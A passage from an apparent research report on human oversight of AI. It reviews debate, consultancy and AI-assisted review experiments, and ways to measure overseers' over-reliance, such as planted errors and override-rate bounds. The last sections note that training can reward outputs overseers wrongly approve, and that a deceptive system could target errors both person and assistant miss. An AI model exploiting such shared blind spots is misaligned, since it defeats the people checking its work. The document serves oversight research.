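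Consultancy looks poor partly because the adviser was wrong half of the time, and a developer would be unlikely to deploy such an adviser. If people kept responding in the same way, an adviser that was right on more than about 70% of claims would leave them more accurate than the debates did. With an adviser that was right on 90%, they would score about 79%, still well below the adviser. The experiment had no separate unassisted group, only first verdicts, and did not report how accurate GPT-4o would have been alone. It therefore shows that debate is a better safeguard against an unreliable adviser, but not that debate is better than asking a good one.

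In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and questions about little-known scientific developments. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy on the question under debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy again made no significant difference.

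Those percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. The rise is statistically significant, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing. It would also have risen if the debate had only made people doubt their beliefs and guess, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. As in the COVID-19 study, people's first verdicts were used in place of an unassisted group. The debating model had no score of its own, but the experiments with AI judges provide a close substitute, because five commercial models answered questions from the same set before reading any debate and got 85% to 93% right.

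### When the AI gives its honest answer

Recchia and colleagues tested the more realistic situation in which the AI gives its own best answer. They asked 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to investigate to help them check its answer.

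Participants were right on 73% of questions with the list and 74% without it, and neither group did better than someone who always copied GPT-4. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they saw it and again after their research. This happened even on the 12 questions where GPT-4 was wrong, although the rise was smaller than on the others. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation.

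Recchia and colleagues attribute the second rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but every group that did the research saw GPT-4's answer first. Some of the questions may instead have led any non-expert to the wrong conclusion. Including a group that researched before seeing the answer would have separated these explanations.

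An earlier experiment in the same project did include a form of debate. People who chatted with a language model about similar questions answered 69% correctly, compared with 73% for those who also read the model's arguments for both answers and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped people more than consulting a frontier model that gives its own answer.

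AI critics, which point out flaws in another model's work, show a similar pattern. *Human-AI Complementarity* summarises a 2024 study in which CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code, outperformed individual people, but a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

A person and an AI can score higher together than either does alone, but this does not prove that the person can detect the AI's errors. In an influential 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose a person using this strategy knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 60% of all questions, including 60% of those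 the person doesn't know. Together they score 30 + 0.6 × 70, or 72%, although the person cannot spot any of the model's errors on questions they don't know. If the model improves until it also correctly answers every question the person knows, the person no longer raises the score.

The evidence for this strategy is indirect. On factual questions, people sent an average of about 5.6 messages in conversations that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 4.5 in the others. They may have talked longer because those questions were harder. But the possibility matters for oversight, because a method that works only while people know things the AI doesn't will fail once they no longer do, which is when they need it most.

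### Checks during ordinary oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to remain aware that they may over-rely on the output. Awareness is hard to measure, so an organisation can measure how overseers behave instead, but each available indicator can look good even when the overseers are failing.

The most direct method is to mix cases with known errors into the queue, as in the planted-error trials. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. The queue also needs cases that someone has confirmed to be correct, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. The method's greatest weakness is that it only tests errors somebody has already found. Errors that the system, the assistant and the experts all overlook never become test cases, so reviewers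 can score very well despite a large shared blind spot. It helps to include errors that came to light through complaints or incidents, because they escaped the usual checks.

Withholding the assistant's advice on a random share of cases measures how much the advice influences reviewers, even when the correct answers are unknown. This method doesn't show whether the influence is good, and it can miss influence that has become a habit. If reviewers' agreement with the assistant on the cases without advice rises from 88% to 94% over a year, they may have become more skilled or merely learned to predict the assistant's answers.

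Override rates are easy to collect, but like approval rates they do not show whether reviewers rejected the right verdicts, even when they match the AI's error rate. They are more useful for setting an upper limit:

share of the AI's errors caught ≤ override rate / AI error rate

If an AI's verdicts are wrong on 4% of cases and reviewers override only 1%, the reviewers catch at most a quarter of the errors. To learn the error rate, an organisation needs people who have not seen the AI's verdicts to judge a random sample of cases, including ones that reviewers approved. Finding 20 errors in 500 cases gives an estimate of 4%, with a confidence interval from about 2.5% to 6.1%, so the maximum share of errors that reviewers catch could be anywhere from 16% to 40%. If the people judging the sample make the same mistakes as the AI, they will underestimate its error rate and make the reviewers look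 better than they are.

Recording people's verdicts before showing them the assistant's advice is most informative when they can do the task themselves. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, participants initially assigned the correct answer an average probability only slightly above 50%. People lose almost nothing by abandoning such a judgment, so a high rate of switching would be no cause for alarm. The overseers' limited independent knowledge would be more worrying. A low rate of switching is equally ambiguous, because people who learned from the same sources as the assistant may agree with it from the start.

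Practice changed the effect of assistance in the fact-checking experiments, so an organisation should repeat these measurements regularly and whenever it changes the system or the assistant.

### Whether accuracy is worth some lost independence

An overseer's job is to catch harmful outputs, and someone who catches more of them with help is better at it, even if the help makes their judgment less independent. Insisting on unassisted review could mean knowingly letting more harm through. This argument is strong when the organisation acts only on the overseer's final verdict. It is weaker when the assistant's own verdict also counts. Take 100 harmful outputs and these invented figures:

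| Who checks | Harmful outputs missed |
| --- | --- |
| Unassisted person | 40 |
| Assistant | 30 |
| Assisted person | 25 |
| Assistant and unassisted person, either can block | 12 |
| Assistant and assisted person, either can block | 24 |

The unassisted person's misses are independent of the assistant's, so both miss 40% of 30, or 12. The assisted person misses only 25, but the assistant also missed 24 of these. The assisted person is therefore clearly better as the only check, but lets through twice as many harmful outputs as the unassisted person when used as a second check alongside the assistant. Blocking whatever either of them flags also causes more false alarms, so the unassisted arrangement is not automatically preferable.

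Overall accuracy can also hide a change in which errors people make. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, people judged detailed plans for a robot. Unassisted people missed 10.3% of the unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% when they had Sonnet's candidate answers and 15.1% when they had Gemini's smaller questions. Assisted people were better at recognising safe plans, but few developers would accept more missed unsafe plans in exchange for fewer false alarms.

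The stronger objection concerns errors that the person and the assistant share. Because they agree, nobody has a disagreement to prompt a second look, and the error looks like a correct verdict. If developers train a system on these verdicts, they reward it for outputs that its overseers wrongly approve, and such outputs may become more common. An accuracy figure measured before the training would then be too optimistic. A system that tries to deceive its overseers would have even more reason to concentrate on errors that both the person and the assistant miss. *Human-AI Complementarity* argues that a person and an AI together may be harder to exploit than either alone, but this requires them to have different weaknesses.

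An organisation can have people judge a random sample of the outputs without assistance and still keep most of the benefit of assistance. Their verdicts would expose some of the errors that assisted overseers share with the assistant. With the figures above, an unassisted person would catch about 60% of the errors that the assistant missed in that sample.
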